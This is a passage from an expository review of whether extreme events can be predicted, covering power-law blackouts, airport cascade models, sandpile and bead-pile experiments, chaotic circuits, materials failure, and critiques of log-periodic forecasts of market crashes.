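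The history of electricity demand provides a third test, because demand growth drives the OPA model towards its critical load. American electricity use hardly grew between the mid-2000s and about 2020. If upgrades continued in those years, the OPA model predicts that the grid moved away from the critical point and its largest blackouts became rarer, whereas the city account predicts no such change. Nesti and colleagues fitted most of that period as a single block, so their exponent does not show whether the largest blackouts became rarer.

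Neither account covers all heavy-tailed outages. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (Hartmann, Deng and colleagues, 2023) covers unplanned failures of single generators, lines and transformers in Europe and North America, but excludes blackouts. The durations of these failures still had power-law tails. The exponent μ was mostly between 0.8 and 1.1 for generators, and about 0.1 for transformers in the north-western United States, since a broken transformer can take a very long time to replace. Energy lost is power multiplied by time, so slow repairs alone can give it a heavy tail.

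The causes of heavy-tailed repair times are also disputed. Utilities must balance the cost of repair crews against the risk of long outages, and Hartmann and colleagues suggest that this trade-off could tune the system to a critical point. They also consider highly optimised tolerance, in which crews are stationed where failures are common, so remote faults take longest to repair. They found that the timing of outages was mostly random noise with some traces of self-organised criticality, while highly optimised tolerance fitted the durations better. *Typical models of the distribution system restoration process* (2026) produces a heavy tail without either mechanism. It models restoration times as lognormal for events of each size, and pooling events of different sizes produces the tail.

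Local distribution networks usually branch like trees, so when a line fails, its load has no parallel path to move to and overloads can't spread as they do in a transmission grid. The distribution of event sizes still has a heavy tail. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) reports an approximate power law for the number of outages in an event, and *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (2025) shows one for the cost to customers. Storms that break many lines at once are a likelier cause than spreading overloads.

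*Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) provides the strictest recent test, examining the tails at five utilities. A power law passed at three utilities and a truncated lognormal at four, and a likelihood comparison between the two was inconclusive. The paper still uses the power law as a convenient approximation for an index of resilience, without claiming that it is the true distribution.

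Others have tried to use the exponent as a warning sign. *Predicting Power Grid Failures Using Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) fits Texas outages from 2014 to 2022 and treats a value approaching 1 as a sign that the grid is becoming unstable. Two of the same researchers later claimed that this method could have forecast the Texas power crisis of February 2021 by 6 to 12 months. But they made the forecast after the event, and earlier outages could not have predicted the extreme freeze that started the crisis. A falling exponent might still show that a grid is vulnerable to a freeze, but an exponent estimated from a few dozen outages is so imprecise that it will sometimes cross a threshold by chance.

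### Airports

In that follow-up, *A Self-Organized Criticality Model of Extreme Events and Cascading Disasters*, Salvaña, Bolingot and Tangonan (2025) apply self-organised criticality to American air traffic. They counted the airports disrupted in each event from 1987 to 2025 and found a power law with μ of 1.4. The only measure of fit they report is an R² of 0.949, so their evidence has the same weakness as the injury study's. They also take the power law as a signature of a critical state, although one storm can close several airports. In January 2023, the failure of a single federal notice system grounded flights across the country without a cascade.

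The study uses a sandpile model of an airport network. Stress arrives at random airports, 0.1 units at a time, and an airport whose stress exceeds 1 fails and transfers a share β of its stress to its neighbours. The study compares today's hub-and-spoke layout with a dense point-to-point network and a set of loosely connected regions.

| Share of stress passed on (β) | Hub-and-spoke | Point-to-point | Separate regions |
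|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.1% | 0.2% | not reported |
| 0.99 | 37.1% | 61.6% | 32.7% |

The figures are the probabilities of a system-wide failure. At β = 0.5, no cascade in any layout reached more than 16 airports. The comparison suggests that extra direct routes, which look like redundancy, can give a disruption more ways to spread. But this result depends almost entirely on β, which the researchers chose instead of measuring. Cancelling a flight removes some of the stress from the system, so a value as high as 0.99 would need evidence from real delays.

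The climate scenarios call for even more caution. With stronger hurricanes, the share of cascades that hit more than ten airports rises from 12.4 to 30.2 per cent. Salvaña and colleagues also describe frequent outages affecting a billion passengers, but they count 80,000 passengers per airport, so a billion would require 12,500 airports to fail at once.

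## Laboratory and simulation experiments on predicting large events

Loss records give the sizes and dates of events but hardly anything about the state of the system beforehand. Researchers can record that state completely in a laboratory pile or a computer model, so they can test Bak's claim that nobody can foresee a large avalanche in a critical system.

### A pile of steel beads

For *Avalanche prediction in Self-organized systems* (2008), Ramos, Altshuler and Måløy built a pile of beads so thin that a camera could see every bead. They fixed a 60-centimetre row of 4-millimetre steel beads, with random gaps, between two vertical glass plates 4.5 millimetres apart. They dropped more beads onto the middle, one at a time, and photographed the pile after each drop, once it settled. Beads could leave at the open ends. The experiment ran for more than 310 hours and 55,000 drops, and the pile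 held 3,315 beads on average.

Avalanche size was the number of beads that moved between successive photographs. Sizes followed a power law over most of a thousandfold range, with a density exponent of 1.6, or μ = 0.6. Large avalanches, defined as those of more than 100 beads, happened every 26 drops on average. The gaps between them followed an exponential distribution, as they would if large avalanches came at random. Avalanches tended to be slightly bigger just before a large one, but the effect was too weak to predict large avalanches.

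The photographs were more useful. The researchers divided each one into cells, one per bead, so that each cell contained all the points nearer to its bead than to any other. They calculated a shape factor for each cell, C²/(4πA), where C is the cell's perimeter and A is its area. The factor is 1.103 for a regular hexagon, the shape of the cells in the tightest packing, and 1.273 for a square, so a higher average means a more disordered pile. Disorder rose steadily for about 50 drops before a large avalanche, and it rose most in the parts of the pile where large avalanches usually occurred.

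To turn this into a forecast, the researchers switched on an alarm whenever the average shape factor was higher than it had been 50 drops earlier. The alarm was on 51 per cent of the time and caught 62 per cent of large avalanches. An alarm switched on at random for the same share of the time would have caught 51 per cent. The chance that the next bead would start a large avalanche was about 4.7 per cent with the alarm on and 3.0 per cent with it off. A refined version, which also stayed on for 12 drops after each large avalanche, caught 65 per cent while on half the time.

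The effect is modest but unlikely to be luck, since the share caught varied by only about four percentage points between ten separate stretches of 5,000 drops. The researchers chose the 50-drop comparison after seeing the pattern in the same data, which probably makes the effect look slightly larger than it is. Even so, the result refutes the idea that a power law by itself rules out prediction. It also shows why a loss record may be the wrong place to look for warnings, because the sizes and dates of these avalanches gave almost no warning.

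Ramos (2011), in *Scale Invariant Avalanches*, argues that the result arose because the pile was not quite critical. Two-dimensional sandpile models have a μ of about 0.27 at the critical point, and he thinks that energy losses steepen the curve in real systems. A steeper curve, with a higher μ, makes the average avalanche much smaller relative to the largest. If the largest possible avalanche has a size of one billion, the average is 48 million when μ is 0 but only 21 when μ is 1. When μ is 1, a typical disturbance is far smaller than the whole system, so a large avalanche needs special conditions, and it might be possible to detect them.

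He found such conditions in an earthquake model of blocks joined by springs, which lost 20 per cent of the energy at each slip and had a μ of 0.91. On a grid 128 sites wide, the distance over which sites were correlated averaged 14 sites, but it was 36 sites at 300 steps before a large event and 7 sites at 300 steps after one. The model therefore approached a critical state only temporarily, as a pile does when it sweeps through instability. Researchers have also forecast extreme avalanches in standard models of self-organised criticality, so a system can be predictable even when it is critical.

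### Counting the grains

The Manna model is a sandpile model in which any site with two or more grains passes two of them on, each to a randomly chosen neighbour. A site at rest therefore holds one grain or none. Orzechowski, Sienkiewicz and Fronczak (2026), in *Beyond global density in a stochastic sandpile*, simulated the model on grids of three sizes. On each grid, they added 500 million grains to develop forecasting rules and another 500 million to test them. They called an avalanche extreme if it exceeded a threshold that grows with the grid. On the largest grid, the threshold was about 220,000 topplings, or 13 per site.

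The simplest forecast uses only the load, the share of sites that hold a grain. The researchers judged it by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen state just before an extreme avalanche scores higher than a randomly chosen quiet state, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Load alone scored about 0.96, as expected, since a fuller pile has more grains to release.

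The arrangement of the grains also helped predict extreme avalanches. The researchers compared states with the same number of grains, for which load alone can only score 0.5. The contrast between how full the centre and the edges were still scored 0.92 to 0.97. The centre is usually fuller because grains leave only at the edges, but this contrast was 1.45 to 1.85 times as strong before an extreme avalanche as in quiet states. The researchers hypothesise that an avalanche in an overloaded centre grows larger because it has further to go before it loses grains at the edge.

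| Width of grid | Extremes in the test | AUC, load alone | AUC, load and contrast | Error, load alone | Error, load and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8,108 | 0.954 | 0.985 | 0.228 | 0.118 |
| 64 | 2,741 | 0.967 | 0.993 | 0.191 | 0.075 |
| 128 | 1,309 | 0.974 | 0.996 | 0.170 | 0.059 |

The error is the share of extremes missed plus the share of quiet states that set off a false alarm. On the largest grid, a neural network given data from every site had an error of 0.061, no better than the two numbers used together.

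These scores are far better than the bead pile's, but they are a less direct answer to Bak. According to *Universal predictability of large avalanches in the Manna sandpile model*, from which Orzechowski and colleagues took their threshold, the predictable avalanches are larger than those in the power-law part of the distribution. At those sizes, the grid limits the avalanches and their frequency falls off faster. The large avalanches in the bead pile were mostly within the power-law part.

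### When extremes are rare

An AUC of 0.97 does not mean that 97 per cent of alarms are right. It compares one state of each kind, so it takes no account of how much rarer one kind is than the other. On the largest grid, the 1,309 extremes came in 500 million steps, or one every 382,000. Suppose an alarm catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly fires on 10 per cent of the quiet steps:

- Extremes caught: 0.9 × 1,309 ≈ 1,178
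- False alarms: 0.1 × 500 million ≈ 50 million
- Share of alarms that are right: 1,178 in 50 million, or about one in 42,000

An extreme event is nine times as likely as usual when the alarm sounds, but the alarm is still almost always wrong. Even if the best error in the table, 0.059, were split equally between misses and false alarms, only about one alarm in 11,600 would be correct.

To catch 90 per cent of large events and have half its alarms be correct, a warning system could raise a false alarm on no more than about one in 424,000 quiet steps. Orzechowski and colleagues tested their combined score on 10,000 quiet states, which is too few to measure a rate that low. This standard is harsh because it counts every step as a separate alarm. The load usually changes slowly, so false alarms come in runs, and an operator might experience each run as one long warning.

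The bead-pile alarm discriminated much less well but was right about one time in 21, because large avalanches were common in the bead pile. Real disasters are closer to the Manna case, where large events were rare. If a reactor has a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year, a yearly alarm with the same 90 per cent hit rate and 10 per cent false-alarm rate would be right about one time in 1,100. Such an alarm could justify an extra inspection but would hardly justify an evacuation.

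### Warnings that depend on the model

Forecasting rules that work in one sandpile can fail in another. Shah (2025), in *Prediction of Large Events in Directed Sandpiles*, studied a pile in which grains enter at the top and move only downwards. A site with two or more grains passes one to each of its two neighbours in the row below, and no site topples more than once in an avalanche. This simplicity allows much of the model's predictability to be calculated exactly.

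Shah's load alarm comes on when the pile holds more grains than some threshold, and its advantage over a random alarm fades as the pile grows. By Shah's formula, an alarm that is on half the time catches 61 per cent of large avalanches, defined as those that get at least 80 per cent of the way down, in a pile 256 rows high and 32 sites wide. In a pile 4,096 rows high and 128 sites wide, the figure is only 56 per cent. The load of a bigger pile varies proportionally less around its average, and the usual deviations become too small to affect how far an avalanche runs.

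Another of Shah's alarms ignores the load and uses the time since the last large avalanche. A large avalanche removes grains from its path, so another one in the same place is unlikely for a while. The alarm is switched off for a fixed period after each large avalanche, then stays on until the next. It did only about one percentage point better than chance when applied to the whole pile, because large avalanches in distant places are unrelated. It worked well when applied to a strip about as wide as a large avalanche, and equally well in piles of 144, 256 and 400 rows. The alarm is mainly useful for identifying when and where a large event is unlikely.

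The original sandpile of Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (BTW) is less predictable than Manna's. In *Comparing prediction efficiency in the BTW and Manna sandpiles*, Sapozhnikov, Shapoval and Shnirman (2024) predicted extreme avalanches from the quiet that tends to precede them. This signal remained useful in very large Manna piles but not in very large BTW piles. Shah attributes the Manna model's predictability to repeated toppling, which allows avalanches big enough for ordinary changes in load to matter. But the avalanches that become almost perfectly predictable in very large piles are so rare that Shah doubts the forecasts have any practical use.

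Activity in a sandpile model can rise or fall before a large event depending on the model's rules, so a forecaster who doesn't know the rules can't tell which change is a warning. In *Variable predictability in deterministic dissipative sandpile*, Shnirman and Shapoval (2010) altered the original model so that the loss of grains depended on how an avalanche spread. Activity then increased before strong events instead of decreasing. Their forecasts worked best when the pile was below its critical load and clearly worse when it was above it.

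### Foreseeing and preventing dragon-kings

In *Predictability and suppression of extreme events in a chaotic system*, Cavalcante, Oriá and colleagues (2013), including Sornette, went beyond forecasting large events to preventing them. They built two nearly identical electronic circuits with chaotically fluctuating voltages and currents, one driving the other. Most of the time the driven circuit matched the driver almost exactly, but occasionally it briefly diverged. They measured the size of each such event as the largest difference between the two circuits.

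In nearly a million events, sizes from 0.04 to 1.8 (in the experiment's own units) roughly followed a power law with μ = 1. Above 2.4 there was a clear hump of extra events, which the researchers identified as dragon-kings.

The circuits have an unstable point where all voltages and currents are zero. Near this point, any tiny difference between the circuits grows exponentially. The largest events happened when the driver came very close to the point and stayed there for some time, so the researchers could forecast them by watching the driver alone. A large event was likely when the driver's distance from zero fell below 0.5, compared with a maximum of about 4.

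They then fed a small correction into the driven circuit whenever the driver was below this threshold. The correction was about 3 per cent of the system's size and was active only 1.5 per cent of the time, yet it eliminated the largest events and left small and medium ones unchanged. False alarms hardly mattered, because a needless correction that small did no harm. Ramos mentions a similar remedy for snow avalanches, which is to trigger them deliberately before too much snow builds up.

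The experiment supports Sornette's view that some dragon-kings are preceded by warning signs, but it is weaker evidence that they need a separate mechanism. Cavalcante and colleagues found that the hump contained about as many events as the power law would have predicted above the largest possible size. These dragon-kings therefore look like events from the same power law whose size was capped. The researchers also derived both the power law and the hump from the same unstable point. They could predict the events because they knew where that point was.

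Finding the unstable state responsible for the large events was feasible because the system has only six variables, and the researchers knew its equations and could measure its state. *Using reservoir computer to predict and prevent extreme events* (2020) describes simulations of the same kind of system in which a neural network made the forecasts. Such a method can reduce the need for equations, but it still needs measurements of the right variables. Cavalcante and colleagues conjecture that similar events occur in many large networks of coupled parts, but they leave open whether the responsible unstable states would be easy to find there.

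### Listening to materials break

Tests on materials under load are closer to engineering. Small cracks and collapsing pores give off bursts of sound, called acoustic emission, which instruments can record without seeing inside the sample. *Predicting Failure* (2014), a study of the mineral berlinite under compression, notes that burst energies in porous glass follow an almost perfect power law. It examines whether the smaller bursts can be used to predict the main failure.

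A falling exponent may be a sign that a sample is close to failure. Over a whole test, burst energies follow a power law with a fairly stable exponent μ, but μ measured in short windows falls as failure approaches, so strong bursts become relatively more common. *Approach to failure in porous granular materials under compression* (2014) examined this in simulated rock, where the decline could also serve as a warning. A short window contains few bursts, though, so a small decline would be hard to tell from noise.

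Another sign is that the bursts come faster and faster. If their rate follows a known formula that becomes infinite at the moment of failure, fitting the formula to the early bursts gives a predicted failure time. *Damage spreading in quasi-brittle disordered solids* (2021) tested this on bursts from a computer model of a material that failed after 1,000 seconds. Once less than a quarter of the lifetime remained, the predicted time was within 10 per cent of the true one and always too early, which is safer than being late. The error could still be up to 100 seconds when 250 or fewer remained. The test was also retrospective and used data from the researchers' own model, so the formula may fit a real beam less well.

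Real samples are less orderly. *Experimental evidence of accelerated seismic release without critical failure in acoustic emissions* (2018) reports that three porous silica materials released energy increasingly fast as they neared failure. But the sizes of the bursts did not change as they should near a critical point, perhaps because the materials hardened temporarily as they were squeezed. *Crackling noise during failure of alumina under compression* (2013) found that changes in the sound over time were poorly reproducible in tests on the ceramic alumina. A rule that works on average may therefore fail for a particular sample.

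Even a perfect rule for predicting when materials break would solve an easier problem than the one regulators face. In the laboratory, a press increases the load until the sample breaks, so failure is certain and only its timing is unknown. Regulators must also judge whether a failure will happen at all, since a market boom may end in a slow decline and a badly run plant may close before it has an accident.

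### Systems without a camera

These experiments gave researchers many large events to learn from. The bead pile produced about 1,900 large avalanches, the largest Manna grid supplied 1,339 extreme events for developing the rules, and the circuits produced nearly a million events of all sizes. With this much data, researchers could work out which variable to watch and where to set the threshold. There are far fewer core meltdowns and market crashes to learn from, and a rule with several adjustable settings could fit those few by chance.

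The decisive variables were also visible in the laboratory. Ramos acknowledges that attempts to forecast earthquakes from the internal structure of the crust have had limited results, and that continuous recordings of seismic noise had revealed no precursors of large earthquakes. He suggests one reason is that the changes that make a pile of grains ready to slide may hardly affect how sound travels through it, so a fault could become dangerous without sounding any different from outside.

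Financial and industrial systems have no direct equivalent of the shape factor. The nearest would be a record of who owes what to whom and who would have to sell if prices fell, or of which safety barriers in a plant are working on a given day. Researchers could collect some of this data, but they would have to learn to interpret it mostly from near-accidents and small failures, because only these happen often enough. That works only if small failures build up in the same way as large ones, but in the bead pile the conditions before a large avalanche differed from those at other times.

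## Forecasts of market crashes

Crash forecasters cannot observe a market's internal structure as Ramos and colleagues did when they photographed their beads, so most work from prices alone. The best-known method is the LPPLS model, which fits the rising price of a bubble to a curve that ends on a definite date. Sornette and Johansen (2001), in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, trace the idea to 1991, when Sornette was trying to predict the failure of pressure tanks for the European Ariane rockets. He concluded that composite materials show a recognisable pattern as they approach rupture, and engineers adopted his algorithm as a routine test of the tanks. In 1996 his group and, independently, Feigenbaum and Freund proposed that share prices show a similar pattern before a crash.

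### From imitation to a price curve

*Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (Brée and Joseph, 2013) describes a model in which traders imitate their neighbours. Every trader is either optimistic or pessimistic. At each step, a trader adds up the views of a few neighbours, multiplies the total by a coupling strength K, adds a random impulse and takes whichever view the result favours. When K is small, opinions stay mixed. As K approaches a critical value, large groups come to agree, and a small disturbance can change many traders' views at once.

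The model assumes that K rises smoothly during a bubble and that the hazard rate h rises with it. The hazard rate is the chance of a crash in the next unit of time, given that none has happened yet:

h(t) is proportional to 1/(t_c − t)^α, with α between 0 and 1

The critical date t_c is the moment at which the hazard rate would become infinite.

Traders know about this risk and want compensation for it. If a crash would remove a share κ of the price, they hold the asset only if its price grows at a rate of κ × h for as long as no crash happens. Suppose a crash would cost 30 per cent. A 1 per cent monthly risk then requires growth of 0.3 per cent a month, and a 10 per cent risk requires 3 per cent. The price therefore accelerates as the danger grows, even though each trader is making a fair bet. Adding up the growth over time gives

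ln p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m, with m = 1 − α

where p is the price. If the traders also form a hierarchy, with small groups nested inside larger ones of the same design, the hazard rate oscillates as it rises. If x is the time left, t_c − t, the full formula is

ln p = A + x^m × [B + C cos(ω ln x + φ)]

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t_c | Critical date, when the bubble should end at the latest |
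| A | Logarithm of the price the bubble would reach at t_c |
| B | How far the price starts below that level; negative in a bubble |
| m | How sharply growth accelerates; 0.33 ± 0.18 in past bubbles |
| C | Size of the oscillations |
| ω | How fast the oscillations shorten; 6.36 ± 1.56 in past bubbles |
| φ | Where in its cycle the oscillation stands |

With ω = 6.36, each oscillation is about 2.7 times shorter than the one before, so the peaks might come 270, 100, 37 and 14 days before t_c.

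In the model, a crash is more likely on a day close to the critical date t_c than on any earlier day, but there are so many earlier days that it may well come sooner, so t_c is not a prediction of the day of the crash. The rise in the logarithm of the price equals κ times the accumulated hazard. If the price would double by t_c and a crash would cut it by 30 per cent, the accumulated hazard is 0.69/0.3 = 2.3, and the chance of reaching t_c without a crash is e^(−2.3), or about 10 per cent. With m = 0.33, about 70 per cent of such bubbles would crash before the last tenth of the run-up period.

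Brée and Joseph point out that the model's creators do not justify assuming that K rises smoothly or that the hazard rate follows it. The theory also requires the expected price to rise throughout a bubble, because a hazard rate cannot be negative. Some early fits broke this rule, and Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou later made it a condition of the fit. Feigenbaum had objected that the argument might fail for investors who dislike risk. Sornette and Johansen replied that a constant dislike of risk leaves the shape of the curve unchanged, and that a varying one only adds noise.

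### Why good fits to past bubbles prove little

Formulas of this type closely fit the prices before many famous crashes, but with seven adjustable parameters they also fit curves that have nothing to do with crashes. In *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?*, Jeevanige, Ashrafi and Sudharshan (2026) tested the formula on simulated data from communications networks. R² was 0.999 on data generated from the formula itself, 1.000 on a plain power law without oscillations, and 0.996 on a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off. A high R² therefore does not establish that the oscillations are real, or even that the growth is approaching a critical date.

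Even when the researchers required three full cycles, the method reported a log-periodic pattern in 85 per cent of the plain power laws and 60 per cent of the pure noise series. They then added three statistical checks that the oscillations improved the fit. The combined test accepted every genuinely log-periodic series and rejected all the controls. These series were artificial, but researchers could apply the same test to prices.

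A second problem is that price data only loosely determine t_c, the most important parameter. Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, showed that changing t_c hardly affects the quality of the fit if φ and ω change with it. Such a model is called sloppy. In the fit to the Hang Seng index before the 1987 crash, the error was at least a billion times more sensitive to some combinations of parameters than to others, and t_c belonged to the insensitive ones. Adding or removing a single day's price can therefore shift the predicted date a great deal.

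Brée and colleagues then measured how uncertain the forecasts are when the model is true. They generated 1,000 artificial price series from the formula, with noise like that of the Hang Seng in 1987, and fitted each one. The average estimate settled on the right date about 60 trading days ahead. But a forecaster has only one series, and the typical error of a single estimate was about half the time remaining. With 60 days to go, the 95 per cent range runs from the present day to about 120 days ahead. Brée and colleagues put the 80 per cent range at a third of the remaining time either way. If errors are normally distributed, that range would contain the true date only 50 per cent of the time, and a correct 80 per cent range would be about 22 to 98 days ahead.

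Jeevanige and colleagues did much better on their own artificial data, locating t_c to within about six steps from 400 steps away. Noise probably explains the difference. Brée and colleagues used errors that persist from one day to the next, as deviations from a fitted price curve do, and persistent errors are easily mistaken for part of the curve. Brée and colleagues also chose the 1987 crash because the formula fits it better than other crashes, so most real cases should be harder.

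Analysts often build a forecast window by fitting the curve many times with different start and end dates and recording the spread of t_c. Brée and colleagues argue that this spread does not reliably measure the uncertainty, and that the published windows are narrower than even their favourable test would justify.

Feigenbaum tested for log-periodic oscillations in the data before the 1987 crash. Using all the data, he could not reject their presence at the 95 per cent level, but he could when he left out the last year. Sornette and Johansen called it naive to discard the data nearest the critical point, where the pattern should be clearest. This is a defence of the theory as a description of 1987, but it does not help anyone who wants a year's notice, since a forecaster in 1986 would have had only the shortened record.

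The analyst also has to make several choices before fitting the model. A bubble is supposed to start at the lowest price since the previous crash, but Brée and colleagues note that an earlier analysis started four of the eight Hang Seng bubbles later. Analysts can fit either the price or its logarithm. Johansen and Sornette recommended fitting the price when a crash removes a share of the excess over fundamental value and that excess was already large when the bubble began. Brée and Joseph observe that the second condition cannot hold if the price has more than doubled, because the fundamental value would then have to be negative.

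Even with this freedom, the record is mixed. Brée and Joseph fitted the formula to the price rises before 11 crashes of the Hang Seng between 1970 and 2008. Only seven of the fits had parameters within the ranges that Johansen and Sornette had set after studying earlier cases. For the S&P 500, proponents had claimed that all five bubbles they identified between 1950 and 2008 preceded well-known crashes. Brée and colleagues defined a crash as a fall of more than 15 per cent within 12 weeks and found 12 in that period. Only two of the five bubbles preceded one of these, so the method missed the other ten.

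A forecast can also count as a success if the bubble fades without a crash, because the model's proponents accept that a bubble may end in "a less-dramatic leveling off" of growth. This is consistent with the theory, in which a crash is likely but not certain. But because the forecast allows a crash before t_c, a crash at t_c or no crash, no one can identify a miss without a precise scoring rule set in advance.

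### Rising variance

A measure with fewer adjustable parameters would leave less room for such choices. Volatility is the obvious candidate because theory predicts that fluctuations grow as a system loses stability. In *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?* (1998), Laloux, Potters and colleagues rejected the log-periodic forecasts but suggested investigating a systematic rise in volatility as a precursor.

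Analyses of past prices give this some support. Brée and Joseph cite an analysis by Markwat and colleagues, who found that global crashes tended to follow local and regional ones and that interest rates and market volatility helped to predict them. They also cite a model by Kim and colleagues that combined changing volatility with heavy-tailed shocks and gave warnings up to a year before crashes, including that of 29 September 2008. Both studies analysed known crashes, but volatility also rises in many periods that end without a crash, so the number of false alarms matters as much as the number of crashes predicted.

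Jeevanige and colleagues tested warning methods on 12 simulated network collapses, in which overloaded parts failed and passed their load to others. They set each method so that it raised no false alarms. A warning based on rising variance and rising correlation between successive readings detected three of the 12, a median of 35 steps ahead. LPPLS detected none. A machine-learning classifier detected all 12, a median of about 325 steps ahead, but it was trained on collapses from the same simulator, and no one has a comparable supply of labelled market crashes.

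### Two bets in the 1990s

Forecasts made in advance avoid most of these problems, because the forecaster cannot adjust the curve after seeing the crash. In May 1995 Sornette privately told Jean-Pierre Aguilar, of the French fund manager CFM, that a log-periodic analysis pointed to a crash in Japanese government bonds at the end of the month. CFM spent $1 million on put options, which gain value when prices fall. The crash did not come, and CFM avoided a loss only by trading carefully out of the position. Aguilar, Bouchaud and their CFM colleagues disclosed the episode in Laloux et al. (1998), because physicists were then citing a different, successful bet as proof of the method.

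That bet concerned October 1997, when world share prices fell sharply. Several groups had expected the fall. Researchers at the University of Liège had announced their forecast in the Belgian magazine *Tendances* on 18 September, and an options bet based on log-periodic analysis paid five to one. CFM had also calculated a date around the end of October but judged the evidence too weak to bet on.

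Laloux and colleagues examined the forecast without a seven-parameter fit. If oscillations shorten towards a critical date, the gaps between successive low points of the price should shrink by a constant ratio. The gaps between the first four major lows of the S&P 500 from 1994 were 403, 182 and 97 days, so the ratios of successive gaps were 0.45 and 0.53. These ratios imply a next gap of about 48 days, and the actual gap was 44 days.

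The October forecast was correct about one date, but the same sequence also predicted another low about 20 days later, at the end of November, and perhaps a further one nine days after that. Neither occurred. The S&P 500 rebounded strongly the day after the October fall and reached a new high about a month later. In Hong Kong, where a serious crash did occur, the index had at least two additional deep lows that broke the constant ratio.

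The odds also make the success less impressive. A payout of five to one implies that the options market put the chance of such a fall at about 20 per cent. If both bets had those odds, someone choosing dates at random would win at least one of the two 36 per cent of the time. Two trials are too few to show whether the method works.

Laloux and colleagues tested a related method more thoroughly. Gluzman and Yukalov, who invented it, extrapolated the next month's price from the previous three to five months. They had also forecast the October fall, but they then forecast a 13 per cent drop for March 1998, when the S&P 500 rose by 5 per cent. Applied to every month from 1990 to early 1998, the method had average errors of 6 to 12 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent for assuming that the price would stay the same.

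### Sealed forecasts

Sornette's group at ETH Zurich tried to settle the matter with a public test, the Financial Bubble Experiment, which began in November 2009. It tested the hypotheses that researchers can diagnose a bubble before it ends and that they can predict a window for its end better than chance. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010) explain in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* that publishing forecasts in advance could have moved markets and raised questions of liability, while publishing them afterwards would have led people to suspect that the group had selected its successes.

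They solved this with cryptography:

1. Write the forecast in a document.
2. Compute the document's digital fingerprint, a string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the document.
3. Publish the fingerprint on a public server that records the date.
4. Release the document about six months later, so that anyone can check it against the fingerprint.

They scanned thousands of price series a week for candidates and kept those that fitted the formula best. They then varied the period of the fit, added artificial series with similar noise, and used the range of results to publish a narrow and a wide window for t_c, the estimated end of the bubble. The narrow window was meant to have a 60 per cent probability of containing the actual end, and the wide one 90 per cent.

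The first round covered four assets.

| Asset | What happened | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian share index | Growth stopped within the window; an 11 per cent fall came about two weeks after it closed | Success |
| Gold | 13 per cent fall, beginning inside the window | Success |
| European corporate bond index | Growth had slowed one to two months before the forecast; largest later fall 0.7 per cent | Bubble had ended too early |
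| Cotton | 12 per cent fall inside the window, then a strong rebound | Unresolved |

The round tested changes of trend more than crashes. None of the falls would meet the 15 per cent criterion of Brée and colleagues. The researchers said they were aiming at moderate bubbles, because crashes like those of 1987 or 2000 come once or twice a decade and testing forecasts of them would take longer than an academic career. Some of the forecast windows were also very wide. Gold's 90 per cent window ran for nearly 11 months, from 13 October 2009 to 7 September 2010, and began before the forecast was made. The researchers had not defined a success in advance, though they acknowledged that they would have liked to.

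A second round of forecasts followed in May 2010. The second volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2010) named seven assets and gave forecast windows for four of them: palladium, platinum, the Nasdaq index and American property shares. The wide windows lasted 67 to 116 days.

The third round was much larger. In the third volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) identified 27 bubbles using prices up to 10 November 2010 and gave windows for 25. When they opened the document in May 2011, they scored the windows on a scale they called "somewhat subjective". Fifteen forecasts received the full mark of 1, five received 0, and three received the worst mark, −1. Copper and sugar had no score.

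Fifteen full marks out of 23 would be impressive if the forecasts were independent. If each forecast had a 30 per cent chance of earning a full mark by luck, 15 or more would do so in about one experiment in 2,000. But if all the assets moved together, the forecasts would all succeed or all fail, and the chance of 15 or more full marks would be 30 per cent.

The second assumption is closer to what happened. Woodard and colleagues flagged every asset that had a major correction within three days of 10 November, and at least 20 of the 25 dated assets are flagged. They include share indices in London, Hong Kong and Mumbai as well as corn, cotton and the Australian dollar. The Jakarta index, F5 Networks, Starbucks and United Rentals are clearly not flagged. These four are the nearest thing to independent tests. One received the full mark, one received 0, and the other two were among the three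 outright failures.

Timing weakens the result further. The 90 per cent windows of 23 of the 25 assets began on or before 10 November, the last day of the data, so most of the forecasts put the end of the bubble at about that date. The fingerprint went online on 12 November, so some of the falls may have begun before anyone outside the group could verify that a forecast existed.

The experiment still provides better evidence than fits to past bubbles, because the group committed itself to 33 dated forecasts and published the failures. It shows that the group recognised overheated markets shortly before a common fall in November 2010, but not that the formula did better than a simple rule, such as listing the assets that had risen fastest. A control list chosen by that rule and sealed at the same time would have tested this. In 2001, Sornette and Johansen had proposed judging a record of predictions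 against what luck alone would produce on the same bets, but this requires a fixed definition of a win.

Cao, Shao and colleagues (2025) extended the formula in *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model*, combining it with measures of how much news coverage a share receives and how positive the coverage is. A neural network trained on these data produced a bubble score. In a simulation using past prices of American shares from 2018 to 2024, trading on the score gave an average return of 34 per cent a year. The log-periodic formula helped to produce the bubble labels that the network learned, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either can recognise a real bubble.

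### How often steep rises end in a crash

A crash forecast is useful only if it improves on the base rate, the frequency of crashes after similar price rises. Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You studied sharp rises in the share prices of particular industries. According to Wang and Chen's *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), the study found that such rises predict a higher probability of a crash but not necessarily lower average returns.

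The two findings are compatible. If half of the industries that had soared then lost 40 per cent and the other half gained 40 per cent, the average return would be zero, but the risk of a crash would be very high. An investor who sold after every steep rise would avoid many crashes but miss equally large gains. A regulator would care more about the crashes, especially if the shares were bought with borrowed money.

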